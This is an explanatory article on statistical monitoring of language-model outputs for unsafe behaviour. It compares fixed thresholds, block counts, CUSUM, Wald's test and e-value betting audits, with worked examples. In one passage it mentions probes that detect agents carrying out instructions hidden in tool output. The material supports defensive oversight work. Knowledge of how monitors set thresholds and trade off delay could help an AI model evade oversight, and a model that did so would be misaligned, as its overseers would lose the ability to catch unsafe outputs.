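# Detecting when a model's outputs turn unsafe: sequential tests compared with fixed thresholds

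## What a safety monitor watches and how its errors are counted

A safety monitor is a program that checks an AI model's outputs while the model is in use and raises an alarm when they look unsafe. The alarm may cut an answer short, send the case to a slower but better checker, or bring in a person. Developers train language models to avoid harmful output and test them before release, but no test set contains every prompt users will later type, so some checking has to happen while the model is running.

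Suppose a chatbot answers questions from the public, and a second model, a safety classifier called the verifier, gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. The score, also called the safety signal, is near 1 if the answer looks harmless and near 0 if it looks dangerous. Nobody labels the live answers as safe or unsafe, so the monitor has only the scores, and some of them are wrong. A harmless answer about household bleach may get 0.2, and a harmful one in polite wording may get 0.9. The monitor has to decide from a series of these scores whether to raise an alarm, and do so early enough for the alarm to be useful.

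### Kinds of stream

The amount of output that each score covers can vary widely. A verifier can score every token (a word or piece of a word) as the chatbot writes it, or every turn of a conversation. The formal set-up in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) allows an observation to be a token, a reasoning step or a whole reply. In *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025), the verifier gives a score after each action taken by an agent, which is a model that carries out a task through a series of actions such as tool calls and pieces of code. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) considers the widest stream, in which each observation is a completed interaction and the stream runs across all users for as long as the system is deployed.

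The unit a monitor scores determines how long the stream is and how much information each new score adds. A response may have a hundred tokens or so, a conversation has a handful of turns, and an agent run has a number of steps that isn't known in advance. Traffic from many users has no natural end. Scores within one response or conversation also overlap heavily. When the verifier judges turn five, it usually judges turns one to four again, so five low scores in one conversation are weaker evidence than five low scores from unrelated users. Xie points out that traffic across users isn't independent either, because people adapt their prompts to earlier answers and the documents a system retrieves change over time.

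### Two questions about the same scores

Someone watching the chatbot may want to know whether a particular sequence, such as an answer, a conversation or an agent run, is unsafe. Or they may want to know whether the stream has changed since its baseline, a period in which the operator checked the system and found its behaviour acceptable. Xie phrases these two questions as "Is this answer good?" and "Has the system's behavior changed?"

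Whether a sequence is unsafe and whether the model's behaviour has changed are easily confused questions, but they can have opposite answers. If 1% of a chatbot's answers were unsafe during the baseline and 1% are unsafe now, nothing has changed, but some answers are still unsafe. If an update makes the chatbot refuse every question about medicines, its behaviour has changed, though no single answer is dangerous. The two questions also require different data. An operator needs labelled past sequences to judge whether a sequence is unsafe, but a record of baseline scores can be enough to look for a change.

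The size of the units in a stream does not determine what a monitor is trying to detect. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) looks for a change within a single response, where the tokens are faithful to the source text until the model starts making things up. The unknown moment of such a shift is called the change point. Sadhuka and colleagues ask only whether an agent's run will end in a correct result. Their label covers the whole run, and their set-up does not require a moment at which the run went bad.

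### Weighing the evidence

Statisticians treat both questions as a choice between two hypotheses. The null hypothesis is that the conversation is safe, or that the stream still follows its baseline. The alternative is that the conversation is unsafe, or that the stream has changed. Raising an alarm means rejecting the null hypothesis.

What a single score contributes to that choice is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the score is under the alternative than under the null. Suppose the operator of the chatbot sorts past turns into three bands and counts how often each band occurs (the figures are invented):

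| Score of the turn | Share of turns in safe conversations | Share of turns in unsafe conversations | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (0.7 or more) | 80% | 48% | 0.6 |
| Middling (0.3 to 0.7) | 18% | 36% | 2 |
| Low (below 0.3) | 2% | 16% | 8 |

A low score is eight times as common in unsafe conversations as in safe ones, so it counts strongly towards an alarm. A high score counts mildly against an alarm. If the turns are independent, the ratios multiply, so five middling scores in a row, each with a ratio of 2, give a combined ratio of 2⁵ = 32. If only one conversation in a thousand is unsafe to begin with, this moves the odds from 1:999 to 32:999, a probability of about 3%. The probability would be 97% only if half of all conversations were unsafe to begin with.

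In practice, scores are rarely independent, so multiplying their separate ratios counts the same evidence more than once. Sadhuka and colleagues avoid this by computing one ratio for the whole sequence of scores so far. This ratio is the probability of that exact sequence among failing runs divided by its probability among successful ones. They have to estimate it from past runs, which introduces new errors.

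### Every rule ends in a threshold

In Xie's general form of an online alarm, at each moment the monitor computes a statistic from the scores so far, and it raises an alarm the first time that statistic passes a constant. A sequential test therefore has a threshold too, but it compares that threshold with evidence accumulated over the stream. A fixed-threshold rule uses only the current score or the average of a recent window. Examples of sequential tests are CUSUM, which keeps a running sum that resets to zero whenever it would fall below zero, and tests built on e-values, which are non-negative statistics that average at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true.

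A fixed threshold and a sequential test can disagree about the same conversation. Suppose the threshold raises an alarm on any score below 0.3, and the sequential test raises one when the running product of likelihood ratios reaches 20. A high score has a ratio of 0.6, a middling score 2 and a low score 8. If the scores are high, high, low, high, high, the threshold raises an alarm at the third turn, but the product runs 0.6, 0.36, 2.88, 1.73, 1.04, so the sequential test raises none. If all five scores are middling, none falls below 0.3, but the product doubles each turn and reaches 32 at the fifth, so only the sequential test raises an alarm.

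Which rule is better depends on how harm occurs and what kind of errors the verifier makes. If one dangerous answer is enough to do harm, the fixed threshold gave the correct result for the first conversation, because the good scores around the bad one should not have cancelled it. The product works better if the verifier occasionally gives a low score by mistake and real trouble usually appears as a long run of mediocre scores.

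### Three rules that go by the name of fixed threshold

A good deal of apparent disagreement about whether sequential tests "beat thresholds" comes from comparing them with different things.

The crudest rule is an uncalibrated cutoff on each score. The operator picks a number such as 0.3 because it looks reasonable, or because the score is supposed to be a probability. Sadhuka and colleagues include this rule among their baselines, together with a variant that first corrects the scores so that, of the outputs scored 0.3, about 30% turn out well. This correction applies to outputs that share a given score, so it doesn't determine the number of false alarms, which is how many good sequences fall below the cutoff at some point.

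A calibrated threshold is also a constant cutoff on the current score, but the operator sets it using whole sequences. The operator collects labeled past sequences, keeps the safe ones, records the lowest score each one reached, and places the cutoff so that only a small share of those minima, say 5%, fall below it. The cutoff therefore accounts for the many chances a long sequence has to dip. Schirmer and colleagues use this kind of threshold, as does one of the baselines in *E-valuator*, where the same calibration procedure can be applied to either the current score or the accumulated evidence. Comparing those two versions isolates the effect of accumulation, which a comparison with an uncalibrated cutoff cannot do.

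Calibration needs enough safe sequences. Suppose the operator sets the cutoff at the lowest score found in *n* independent safe sequences. The true false-alarm rate exceeds 5% only if none of the *n* sequences came from the lowest-scoring 5% of the distribution, which has probability 0.95 to the power *n*. That probability falls below 5% once *n* reaches 59. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the same figure as the minimum for certifying any finite cutoff at those levels. The guarantee also assumes that future sequences resemble the calibration set. Gao calibrated monitors that predict from an AI agent's internal activations whether the agent will carry out instructions hidden in a tool's output, and cutoffs meant to give 10% false alarms gave 18.7% and 20.0% on the test cases.

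"Fixed threshold" can also mean an ordinary significance test that an operator reruns whenever new data come in. The threshold is the significance level, usually 0.05, which is valid for a single test at a sample size chosen in advance. Song (2026), in *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data*, lists reusing such a test at every time point among the pitfalls of online monitoring, because each repetition adds another chance of a false alarm.

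### False alarms: per token, per response, or ever

The false-alarm rate is the share of safe sequences on which the monitor ever raises an alarm. Most alarms can be false even when this rate is low, because it is measured over safe sequences rather than over alarms. For example, if 100 of 100,000 conversations are unsafe, a monitor that catches 80 of them and has a false-alarm rate of 1% raises 80 true alarms and 999 false ones.

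Errors can't be counted over the whole sequence when a stream has no end, and Song distinguishes criteria that can be used instead. An operator can bound the probability of a false alarm within some horizon, such as the first million answers, or the probability of ever raising one. The operator can also require a minimum average run length (ARL), which is the mean number of observations before an alarm when nothing has changed.

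These sound like versions of one number. Consider a monitor that misfires on each safe token with probability 1%, independently of the other tokens, while a model writes responses of 120 tokens, about the length in Itkin's data:

| Measure | Value for this monitor |
|---|---|
| False-alarm chance per token | 1% |
| Average run length | 100 tokens |
| False-alarm rate per 120-token response | 70% |
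| Probability of ever alarming on an endless safe stream | 100% |

The false-alarm rate per response is 70% because the chance that all 120 tokens pass without an alarm is 0.99 to the power 120, or about 30%. For a 1% rate per response, the monitor could raise a false alarm on only about one token in 12,000. A reported "1% false-alarm rate" may be per token or per response, and the token-level rates under these two readings differ by a factor of roughly the number of tokens in the response.

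Gao gives limits on the false-alarm rate that hold without assuming the checks are independent. If each of *n* checks has false-alarm probability *p*, the rate for the whole sequence is between *p* and *np* (or 100%, if *np* is larger than that). It is *p* when all the false alarms fall on the same few sequences, and *np* when they never coincide. For the 120-token response the limits are 1% and 100%, so the rate per response can't be inferred from the rate per token with any useful precision. Neighbouring tokens tend to get similar scores. The correlation between consecutive scores from Itkin's best detector was 0.94 on clean text, so the 70% calculated by assuming independence is a reference point and probably too high for a detector like that one.

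Monitors with the same average run length can have different false-alarm rates on a response of a given length. A monitor that fires at the first token in half of all safe streams and at the 199th token in the other half also has an average run length of 100, and its false-alarm rate on a 120-token response is 50%. A bound on the probability of ever alarming is much stricter. If that probability stays below 5%, at least 95% of safe streams never set off an alarm, the average run length is infinite, and the false-alarm rate is below 5% at every horizon. Song notes that the converse does not hold.

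How to count false alarms depends on their consequences and who bears them. Gao argues that the burden on operators grows with the number of tasks or runs flagged, since a task or run is what a reviewer has to open or a user has to wait for, and that this unit can be larger than one response when an agent tries the same task several times. Over months of traffic, an occasional false alarm may be tolerable, and operators can use the average run length to estimate how often to expect one. If an alarm takes a product offline, the chance of ever raising a false one is probably the more useful measure.

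### Missed detections and delay

Power is the share of unsafe sequences, or of real changes, on which the monitor raises an alarm. It means little without the false-alarm rate, since a monitor that always fires has a power of 100%. Researchers often summarise a verifier by its AUROC, the probability that a random unsafe item looks more suspicious than a random safe one, but a high AUROC does not guarantee high power. One of Gao's agent monitors had an AUROC of 0.922, yet at a cutoff set for 5% false alarms it detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Gao had planned for at least 40 such cases and treats the test as too small to settle how good the monitor is, but it is enough to show that the two measures can differ.

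Detection delay is in principle the number of observations between the change and the alarm, but researchers measure it in different ways. Schirmer and colleagues report the fraction of the sequence that has passed when the alarm comes, averaged over the unsafe sequences that the monitor catches. Each of their sequences has a single label, so they measure from the start of the sequence rather than from the point where it became unsafe. Sadhuka and colleagues report the average number of steps before the test rejects a failing run. They call this the average run length and want it to be short, but in change detection the term usually describes the time until a false alarm, which should be long.

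Itkin measures delay in tokens from the onset of the hallucination and gives two averages. The first covers only the onsets that the detector catches. The second covers all onsets, and counts each miss or premature alarm as a delay equal to the number of tokens left in the response after the onset. Suppose ten responses turn bad with 80 tokens still to come, and a monitor catches three of them after 10 tokens each and misses seven. The first average is 10 tokens, and the second is (3 × 10 + 7 × 80) / 10 = 59 tokens. A monitor that fires only on the most obvious cases will look fast by the first average, so a short delay is weak evidence of how long users go unprotected unless the monitor's power is reported with it.

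## A rise in the rate of unsafe outputs: single-score thresholds, windows and CUSUM compared

The simplest change a monitor can look for is a rise in how often a model fails. In an invented example, the verifier marks each of a chatbot's outputs as safe or unsafe. It marks 1% of them unsafe during the baseline and 3% after an update. These figures only approximate the rates of unsafe outputs, but a tripling is still worth knowing about. We assume for now that the outputs are independent.

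A threshold on the single score does badly here. Each output is marked only safe or unsafe, so the monitor has to raise an alarm at every unsafe mark and can't be adjusted to make false alarms rarer. On average, it catches the rise after 33 outputs, but at the baseline rate it also raises a false alarm every 100 outputs.

### Counting in blocks

An operator can make false alarms rarer by counting unsafe outputs in blocks. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm when a block of 100 outputs contains 5 or more unsafe ones. At an unsafe rate of 1%, a block has a 0.34% chance of triggering an alarm, so the average run length is about 291 blocks, or 29,100 outputs, and the chance of a false alarm within the first 10,000 outputs is 29%. If the rate rises to 3% at the start of a block, the chance per block is 18.2%, and detection takes an average of about 5.5 blocks, or 549 outputs. If the rise comes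 halfway through a block whose first half had no unsafe outputs, the average delay is about 590 outputs.

The block rule starts a new count with each block, so it can miss a rise that lasts over several blocks. Three blocks in a row with 4 unsafe outputs each make 12 in 300, where the baseline rate predicts 3. At the baseline rate, 12 or more would occur less than once in 10,000 tries, yet none of the three blocks sets off an alarm. A sliding window always covers the latest 100 outputs, so it doesn't have to wait for a block to end. But it also creates more opportunities for a false alarm, so the operator has to raise the count that triggers one. It still ignores everything before the latest 100 outputs.

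### Wald's test

The statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test in the 1940s. It decides between two fully specified hypotheses, here unsafe-output rates of 1% and 3%, without fixing the amount of data beforehand. An unsafe output is three times as probable under the second as under the first, so its likelihood ratio is 3. The ratio for a safe output is 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98. Taking natural logarithms turns the product of these ratios into a sum. Each unsafe output adds ln 3 = 1.10 to the sum and each safe one subtracts 0.020.

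The test continues while the sum lies between a lower and an upper limit. If the sum reaches the upper limit, the operator concludes that the rate is 3%, and if it reaches the lower limit, that the rate is 1%. Wald's limits depend only on the error rates the operator accepts. For a 5% chance of each error, the upper limit is ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 and the lower is −2.94. The test then needs about 200 outputs on average if the rate is 3% and about 290 if it is 1%. A test with a fixed sample size needs roughly 500 for the same error rates.

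The upper limit of 19 keeps the probability of a false alarm to at most 1/19, however long the test runs. Every sequence of outputs that brings the likelihood ratio up to 19 is at least 19 times as probable under the 3% hypothesis as under the 1% hypothesis. Together, these sequences have a probability of at most 1 under the 3% hypothesis, so they have a probability of at most 1/19 under the 1% hypothesis.

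Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same or lower error rates, sequential or not, needs fewer observations on average than Wald's test, whichever hypothesis is true (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024, *Beyond boundaries*). The proof requires independent observations from one of two known distributions.

### From Wald's test to CUSUM

Wald's test assumes that one hypothesis holds for the whole stream, but a monitor has to detect a change that may come after months of normal behaviour. If the test has a lower limit, it will soon accept the 1% rate and stop. Without that limit, the sum falls by an average of 0.0092 per output while the rate stays at 1%, reaching about −92 after 10,000 outputs. If the rate then rose to 3%, the sum would take about 7,000 outputs just to return to zero.

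In 1954 E. S. Page, who worked on industrial quality control, proposed a rule that avoids this, called CUSUM (short for cumulative sum). Whenever the sum would fall below zero, the monitor resets it to zero, because a negative sum is evidence against a change at the starting point but not against a change that starts now. If W is the sum so far and Z is the logarithm of the new output's likelihood ratio, the new sum is max(0, W + Z). The monitor raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold *h*.

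The reset amounts to a search over possible change points. Bartroff and Tartakovsky derive CUSUM by finding, at each moment, the starting point that makes the evidence for a change strongest. The running sum measures the evidence from that point. CUSUM is also equivalent to starting a new copy of Wald's test at every output, each with only an upper limit, and raising an alarm as soon as any copy reaches that limit. The monitor needs to store only the running sum.

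The table follows one invented stream from the moment the rate rises. The sum is zero at that moment and the threshold is 5.62.

| Position of the unsafe output | Sum just before | Sum just after |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 1.10 |
| 95 | 0 | 1.10 |
| 110 | 0.81 | 1.91 |
| 150 | 1.12 | 2.21 |
| 172 | 1.79 | 2.88 |
| 220 | 1.92 | 3.02 |
| 238 | 2.68 | 3.78 |
| 260 | 3.35 | 4.45 |
| 301 | 3.63 | 4.73 |
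| 320 | 4.36 | 5.46 |
| 331 | 5.25 | 6.35 (alarm) |

In CUSUM, 54 safe outputs cancel one unsafe output, so the 64 safe outputs after position 30 cancel the unsafe output there. From position 95 on, the unsafe outputs are too close together to be fully cancelled, and CUSUM raises an alarm at position 331. The first three blocks of 100 contain 2, 3 and 3 unsafe outputs, so the block rule has not raised an alarm by output 300.

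Hospitals already use the CUSUM. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) describes one that looks for a rise in the share of a hospital's patients who have a bad outcome within a set number of days. The risk-adjusted version gives each patient their own baseline probability of a bad outcome, so a run of very ill patients doesn't count against the surgeons. A chatbot's operator could similarly give each prompt its own probability, if the baseline data show how often each kind of prompt leads to an unsafe output.

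### How fast CUSUM is at the same false-alarm cost

Comparing CUSUM with the block rule is fair only if both have the same average run length. The calculation uses the average change in the sum per output, before and after the rate rises. After the rise the average gain is

0.03 × 1.0986 − 0.97 × 0.0204 = 0.01316.

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(P₁‖P₀), where P₁ is the distribution of an output after the change and P₀ the distribution before it. It is the mean log-likelihood ratio when the data come from P₁, and it measures the average evidence for the change from one observation. Its unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. Before the change, the sum falls by D(P₀‖P₁) = 0.00922 nats per output on average. The two divergences differ because they average over different distributions.

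If the sum stops exactly at *h* when the alarm comes, then approximately

average run length = (eʰ − h − 1) / D(P₀‖P₁)

average delay = (h + e⁻ʰ − 1) / D(P₁‖P₀).

The first formula comes from tracking e^W − W − 1 while nothing has changed. A likelihood ratio averages 1 under the null hypothesis, so the average of e^W stays constant from one output to the next, while −W grows by 0.00922 on average. The reset hardly affects e^W − W − 1, because its slope is zero at W = 0. The quantity therefore starts at zero, gains an average of 0.00922 per output, and reaches eʰ − h − 1 by the alarm. Dividing eʰ − h − 1 by 0.00922 gives the run length. The same argument with W + e^−W − 1 gives the delay.

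For a run length of 29,100, the first formula gives *h* = 5.62 and the second gives a CUSUM delay of 351 outputs, compared with 549 for the block rule. Using blocks of 150 outputs with an alarm at 6 unsafe outputs narrows the gap a little. This rule has a run length of 35,600 and a delay of 507 outputs, compared with about 366 for CUSUM at the same run length.

Both formulas ignore overshoot, the amount by which the sum jumps past the threshold. Overshoot matters a lot with steps of 1.10 and a threshold of 5.62, but this example is simple enough to calculate exactly. If each unsafe output adds 54 points and each safe one subtracts 1, nearly the same ratio as before, an alarm at 259 points has an exact run length of about 29,200 and an exact delay of 354. The comparison with the block rule therefore still holds, but the formulas set the threshold too high. The 259 points equal about 5.3 in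 logarithmic units, while a monitor set at 5.62 has a run length of about 41,000 and a delay of 378. An operator should set the threshold by exact calculation or simulation.

Even then, the run length can take only certain values when the data are zeros and ones, so *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) uses the threshold that gives the smallest achievable run length above the target.

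### What Lorden and Moustakides proved

No rule can be the fastest for every possible change point, because a detector that always fires at output 500 has no delay if the change happens there. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, therefore judged each rule by its worst case, which is the average delay after the change given the least favourable change point and the least favourable history before it. He compared only rules with an average run length of at least some number γ.

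The outputs before a change delay CUSUM's alarm most when they leave the sum at zero. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012) point out in *Quickest Change Detection* that this makes the worst case easy to calculate, since it equals the delay for a change at the first observation. The 351 outputs reported above are therefore already CUSUM's worst-case average. If the sum is above zero when the rate rises, the alarm tends to come sooner.

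Lorden proved that as γ grows without limit, the worst-case delay of any rule is at least about

ln γ / D(P₁‖P₀),

and that CUSUM attains this. Itkin explains the bound as a budget. Each observation after the change supplies D nats on average, a run length of γ requires ln γ nats before the alarm, and the quotient is the number of observations needed. George Moustakides strengthened the result in 1986. He proved that CUSUM has exactly the smallest worst-case delay at every run length, not merely in the limit, provided that its threshold gives that run length exactly.

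Both proofs assume independent observations and known distributions before and after the change. If unsafe outputs always came in pairs, perhaps because users who get one ask again, and the overall rate stayed at 1%, the run length of the 54-point CUSUM with its alarm at 259 would fall from 29,200 to roughly 3,500. Tze Leung Lai later extended the first-order theory to dependent data, but his version of CUSUM conditions each likelihood ratio on all earlier observations, which requires a model of the dependence.

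Lorden's bound is a first-order limit, so it leaves out terms that become negligible only when ln γ is very large. For a run length of γ = 29,100 outputs, it gives a delay of ln 29,100 / 0.01316 = 781 outputs, more than twice the delay that CUSUM achieves, because the omitted terms amount to about 5.7 nats out of 10.3. By the approximate formulas, the bound would come within 10% of the true delay only at run lengths above 10²⁴ outputs. Itkin describes it as a floor that no causal detector can beat, but at the run lengths operators care about, it is safer to treat it as a guide to how delay depends on the size of the change.

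Because of those same missing terms, Lorden's guarantee on false alarms comes with a long detection delay. If one copy of a test has a probability of at most 1/γ of ever firing on a safe stream, then starting a new copy at every observation gives an average run length of at least γ. Setting *h* = ln γ is therefore always valid. For γ = 29,100, the threshold is 10.28, which by the formulas gives a run length above three million outputs and a delay of about 705. An operator who relies on the guarantee instead of calculating a threshold waits about twice as long to detect a change.

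### Rare failures and small changes

Unsafe outputs are often much rarer than 1%. Suppose the rate rises from 0.01% to 0.03%, again a factor of three. Each unsafe output still adds ln 3, but unsafe outputs are one hundredth as frequent, so D(P₁‖P₀) falls to 0.00013. If the operator allows the same number of unsafe outputs between false alarms as before, or a run length of 2.9 million outputs, CUSUM needs about 35,500 outputs to detect the rise, about 100 times as many as before.

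CUSUM needs between 10 and 11 unsafe outputs to detect a tripling of the rate in both cases, whether they arrive within 351 outputs or within 35,500. Another test would not reduce that number much, because almost all the information is in the unsafe outputs. A service with a million outputs a day produces 35,500 in 51 minutes. A service with a thousand a day takes five weeks, and its operator would probably do better to send the model extra test prompts than to wait for users to run into the problem.

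The size of the rise matters just as much. At a run length of 29,100 and a baseline of 1%, a CUSUM designed for the rate that actually occurs takes about 135 outputs to detect a rise to 5%, 351 for a rise to 3% and 915 for a rise to 2%. The delay grows faster than the difference shrinks because, for small changes, the divergence is proportional to the square of the difference.

If the verifier produces a graded score, reducing it to "safe" or "unsafe" also discards information, which usually lowers the divergence and never raises it. Keeping the full score may therefore shorten the detection delay more than changing the test would.

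### When a single-score threshold is enough

When scores are graded, a threshold on the latest score becomes a serious alternative. Walter Shewhart introduced this method to factories in the 1920s and 1930s as the control chart. An inspector plots each measurement and stops the line if one falls outside fixed limits, usually three standard deviations (three sigma) either side of the normal mean. Veeravalli and Banerjee say that Shewhart's method is still widely used because it is simple, but that it can be unacceptably slow to detect small changes.

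The table compares the three-sigma rule with a two-sided CUSUM on normally distributed data. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*, a documentation page for a statistics package, gives the rule's average run length as 370 observations. The CUSUM has the same average run length and is designed for a shift of one sigma. Its values for the first three shifts come from David Siegmund's approximation, which adds 1.166 to the threshold to allow for overshoot. *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) uses the same approximation. At three sigma the approximation is a little low (2.3), so the table gives a directly calculated value instead.

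| Shift in the mean | Average observations to an alarm, three-sigma limit | Average observations to an alarm, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 sigma | 155 | 35 |
| 1 sigma | 44 | 10 |
| 2 sigma | 6 | 4 |
| 3 sigma | 2.0 | 2.5 |

CUSUM detects a one-sigma shift more than four times as fast as the fixed limit, but the fixed limit is slightly faster for a three-sigma shift. This is because the divergence for a shift of *m* sigma is m²/2 nats per observation. A one-sigma shift supplies only half a nat per observation, so evidence has to build up over many observations. A three-sigma shift supplies 4.5 nats per observation, nearly the whole amount needed for an alarm at this run length.

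The fixed limit is faster in the last row partly because that CUSUM was designed for a much smaller shift. Moustakides's theorem implies that, for a shift in a known direction, a CUSUM designed for a three-sigma shift has a worst-case delay no longer than that of a fixed limit with the same run length. But the delays differ by only a fraction of one observation, which hardly justifies the added complexity. If an update makes a model refuse nearly every request, a threshold will show it at once.

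Windows fall between single-score thresholds and CUSUM in detection speed. Averaging four observations at a time halves the standard deviation, so a one-sigma shift in the measurements becomes a two-sigma shift in the average. With limits set for the same run length of 370 observations, detection takes about 14 observations, compared with 44 for single observations and 10 for CUSUM. If the operator has a good idea of the size of the shift, a well-chosen window gives most of the benefit of accumulation.

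Real safety scores are seldom normally distributed. They often sit near one end of their range, with a long tail towards the other. This tail increases false alarms more for a fixed limit than for a CUSUM, which sums many observations so that their tails partly average out. In a simulation in SigmaXL's documentation, strongly skewed data cut the run length of a CUSUM from 370 to about 161. For an exponential distribution, which has the same skewness as the simulated data, the three-sigma rule's run length falls to 55. Both rules give far more false alarms than planned, so neither should be used with limits taken from a table for normal data.

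Quality engineers often use a fixed limit to detect sudden large failures and run a CUSUM alongside it to detect gradual or small ones. The two together raise more false alarms than either alone, so both thresholds have to be a little higher.

### When the new rate is a guess

The CUSUM in the chatbot example was designed for a rise to 3%, but an operator rarely knows the new rate in advance. The table gives the average delay in outputs when the rate rises from 1% to various levels. The middle column, calculated with the approximate formulas, is for a CUSUM designed for the actual new rate, and the last column is for the 54-point CUSUM designed for 3%. All have run lengths of about 29,000.

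| New rate | Block of 100, alarm at 5 | CUSUM designed for the new rate | CUSUM designed for 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 5,650 | 2,290 | 3,200 |
| 2% | 1,970 | 915 | 1,020 |
| 3% | 549 | 351 | 354 |
| 5% | 177 | 135 | 148 |
| 10% | 102 | 46 | 61 |

A moderately wrong guess slows detection only slightly. If the rate goes to 2% or 5%, the CUSUM designed for 3% is only about 10% slower than the ideal one, and it beats the block rule in every row. The slowdown is larger for small rises, and a rise to 1.5% takes 3,200 outputs to detect, 40% more than necessary. At a rate of 1.82%, the average gain from unsafe outputs cancels the average loss from safe ones. Below that rate, the sum drifts downwards even after the change, so an alarm depends on a chance cluster of unsafe outputs.

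The easiest remedy is to run five CUSUMs at once, one for each rate in the table. Raising each threshold by ln 5, or 1.61, keeps the total number of false alarms about the same. This delays detection of a rise to 3% by at most about 122 outputs, so the set still detects it sooner than the block rule does.

The same idea has two more general versions. A mixture averages the likelihood ratio over all the rates that seem possible, with weights chosen in advance. A generalised likelihood ratio uses, for each possible starting point, the rate that best fits the outputs since then. Lorden analysed the second kind in his 1971 paper. According to Veeravalli and Banerjee, both have the same first-order delay as a CUSUM that uses the true rate. Setting the mixture's threshold at γ also ensures a run length of at least γ, whatever the value of γ, while the generalised ratio meets its target only approximately,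 for large γ.

Both methods lose CUSUM's simple update, in which the monitor keeps a single number, because the best-fitting rate depends on where the change began. The work per output therefore grows with the length of the stream. Lai searched only recent starting points, in a window whose size depends on the run length. An alternative is to design an ordinary CUSUM for the smallest rise that would matter and accept some delay on larger ones. Veeravalli and Banerjee report that robust tests built on this kind of worst case keep the simple update and can be much better than the generalised ratio for some changes at moderate run lengths. When nobody can specify the two distributions, a model can learn the increments of the sum from data, as Itkin's detector does.

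A wrong baseline does more harm than a wrong guess about the new rate. Suppose the operator found 100 unsafe outputs among 10,000 and took the baseline to be 1%. The standard error of that estimate is 0.1 percentage points, so a true rate of 1.2% is quite possible. At 1.2%, the 54-point CUSUM has a run length of about 10,000 instead of the planned 29,200, and the error in the baseline would cause two-thirds of its false alarms. Mei (2006), in *Sequential change-point detection when unknown parameters are present in the pre-change distribution*, notes that most of the theory fixes the frequency of false alarms at one known baseline distribution. He instead fixes the delay that the operator can accept for a given new distribution, then makes false alarms as rare as possible. E-detectors keep their bound on the run length over a whole set of possible baselines.

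## Auditing a changed model for toxicity: tests that bet against "nothing has changed"

An operator who has just fine-tuned a model, or replaced it with a new version, knows when any change in its behaviour must have happened, but not whether the new version is less safe than the old one. An auditor can test this by sending prompts to both versions. Every prompt costs money, so the auditor wants to check the results as they come in and stop as soon as they are convincing. Tests built on e-values allow this, and they are easiest to understand as a series of bets.

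### Evidence as winnings

Suppose the null hypothesis is that at most 1% of a chatbot's outputs are unsafe. The auditor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets against this hypothesis on each output in turn. Each bet multiplies the wealth by a payoff of

1 + b(x − 0.01),

where x is 1 if the output is unsafe and 0 if it is safe, and b is the size of the bet, from 0 to 100. If exactly 1% of outputs are unsafe, x averages 0.01 and the payoff averages 1, whatever the size of the bet. If fewer are unsafe, the payoff averages less than 1. The auditor therefore can't expect to make money while the null hypothesis is true, and a large wealth is evidence that it is false.

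With b = 2.02, an unsafe output multiplies the wealth by 3 and a safe one by 0.98. These are the likelihood ratios from Wald's test of a 3% rate against a 1% rate, so that test is also a bet of this kind. After 100 outputs, the auditor's wealth is about 35 if 5 were unsafe, 11 if 4 were, and 3.7 if 3 were.

Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) give the general definitions in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*. The auditor's wealth after 100 outputs is an e-value, since it is never negative and averages at most 1 under the null hypothesis. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the running wealth is a test martingale, which starts at 1 and has an expected next value equal to its current value. Some null hypotheses cover so many distributions that no single bet is both fair under all of them and able to make money. The auditor can then bet against each distribution separately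 and count only the smallest resulting wealth. That smallest wealth is an e-process, which averages at most 1 under the null hypothesis whenever the auditor decides to stop.

### Why the auditor can look at any time

If the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. This is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. To keep the false-alarm probability at or below 5%, the auditor raises the alarm when the wealth reaches 20. In the example, 5 unsafe outputs in 100 are enough for an alarm.

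The reason is that no stopping rule can make fair bets profitable on average. Suppose the true rate is 1% and the wealth reached 20 in more than one audit in 20. An auditor who stopped betting whenever the wealth reached 20 would end more than a twentieth of audits with at least 20 and the rest with at least 0. The average final wealth would then be more than 1, which fair bets can't produce.

The bound covers every moment at once, so the auditor can check the wealth after each output, stop at any point, or continue past the planned end because the result looks promising. An ordinary significance test doesn't allow this. However, the auditor must choose each bet before seeing the output it applies to.

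Ramdas and colleagues describe Ville's inequality as quite tight in practice. The main gap between the bound and the true false-alarm probability comes from overshoot, which happens when the bettor's wealth jumps past the alarm threshold. When a single step can multiply the wealth by as much as 3, overshoot lowers the probability of ever raising a false alarm from 5% to about 3.5%.

### How much to bet

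Any bet in the allowed range keeps false alarms within the bound, but a bad one may never detect anything. The table compares different bets when the true rate is 3%.

| Bet b | Payoff, unsafe output | Payoff, safe output | Average payoff at a 3% rate | Wealth after 100 outputs, 3 unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.99 | 0.99 | 1.02 | 3.0 |
| 2.02 | 3.00 | 0.98 | 1.04 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 5.95 | 0.95 | 1.10 | 1.5 |
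| 10 | 10.9 | 0.90 | 1.20 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 3.00 | 0 |

With b = 10, the average payoff is 1.20 per output, but the auditor typically loses almost everything. A few very lucky streams with many unsafe outputs raise the average. In a typical stream of 100 outputs, 97 are safe and each reduces the wealth by a tenth, which the three wins can't make up for. Because payoffs multiply, long-run growth depends on the average of their logarithm. For b = 10 this average is −0.031 per output, so the auditor loses money in the long run even though the null hypothesis is false. At this rate of unsafe outputs, the same is true of any bet above about 5.7.

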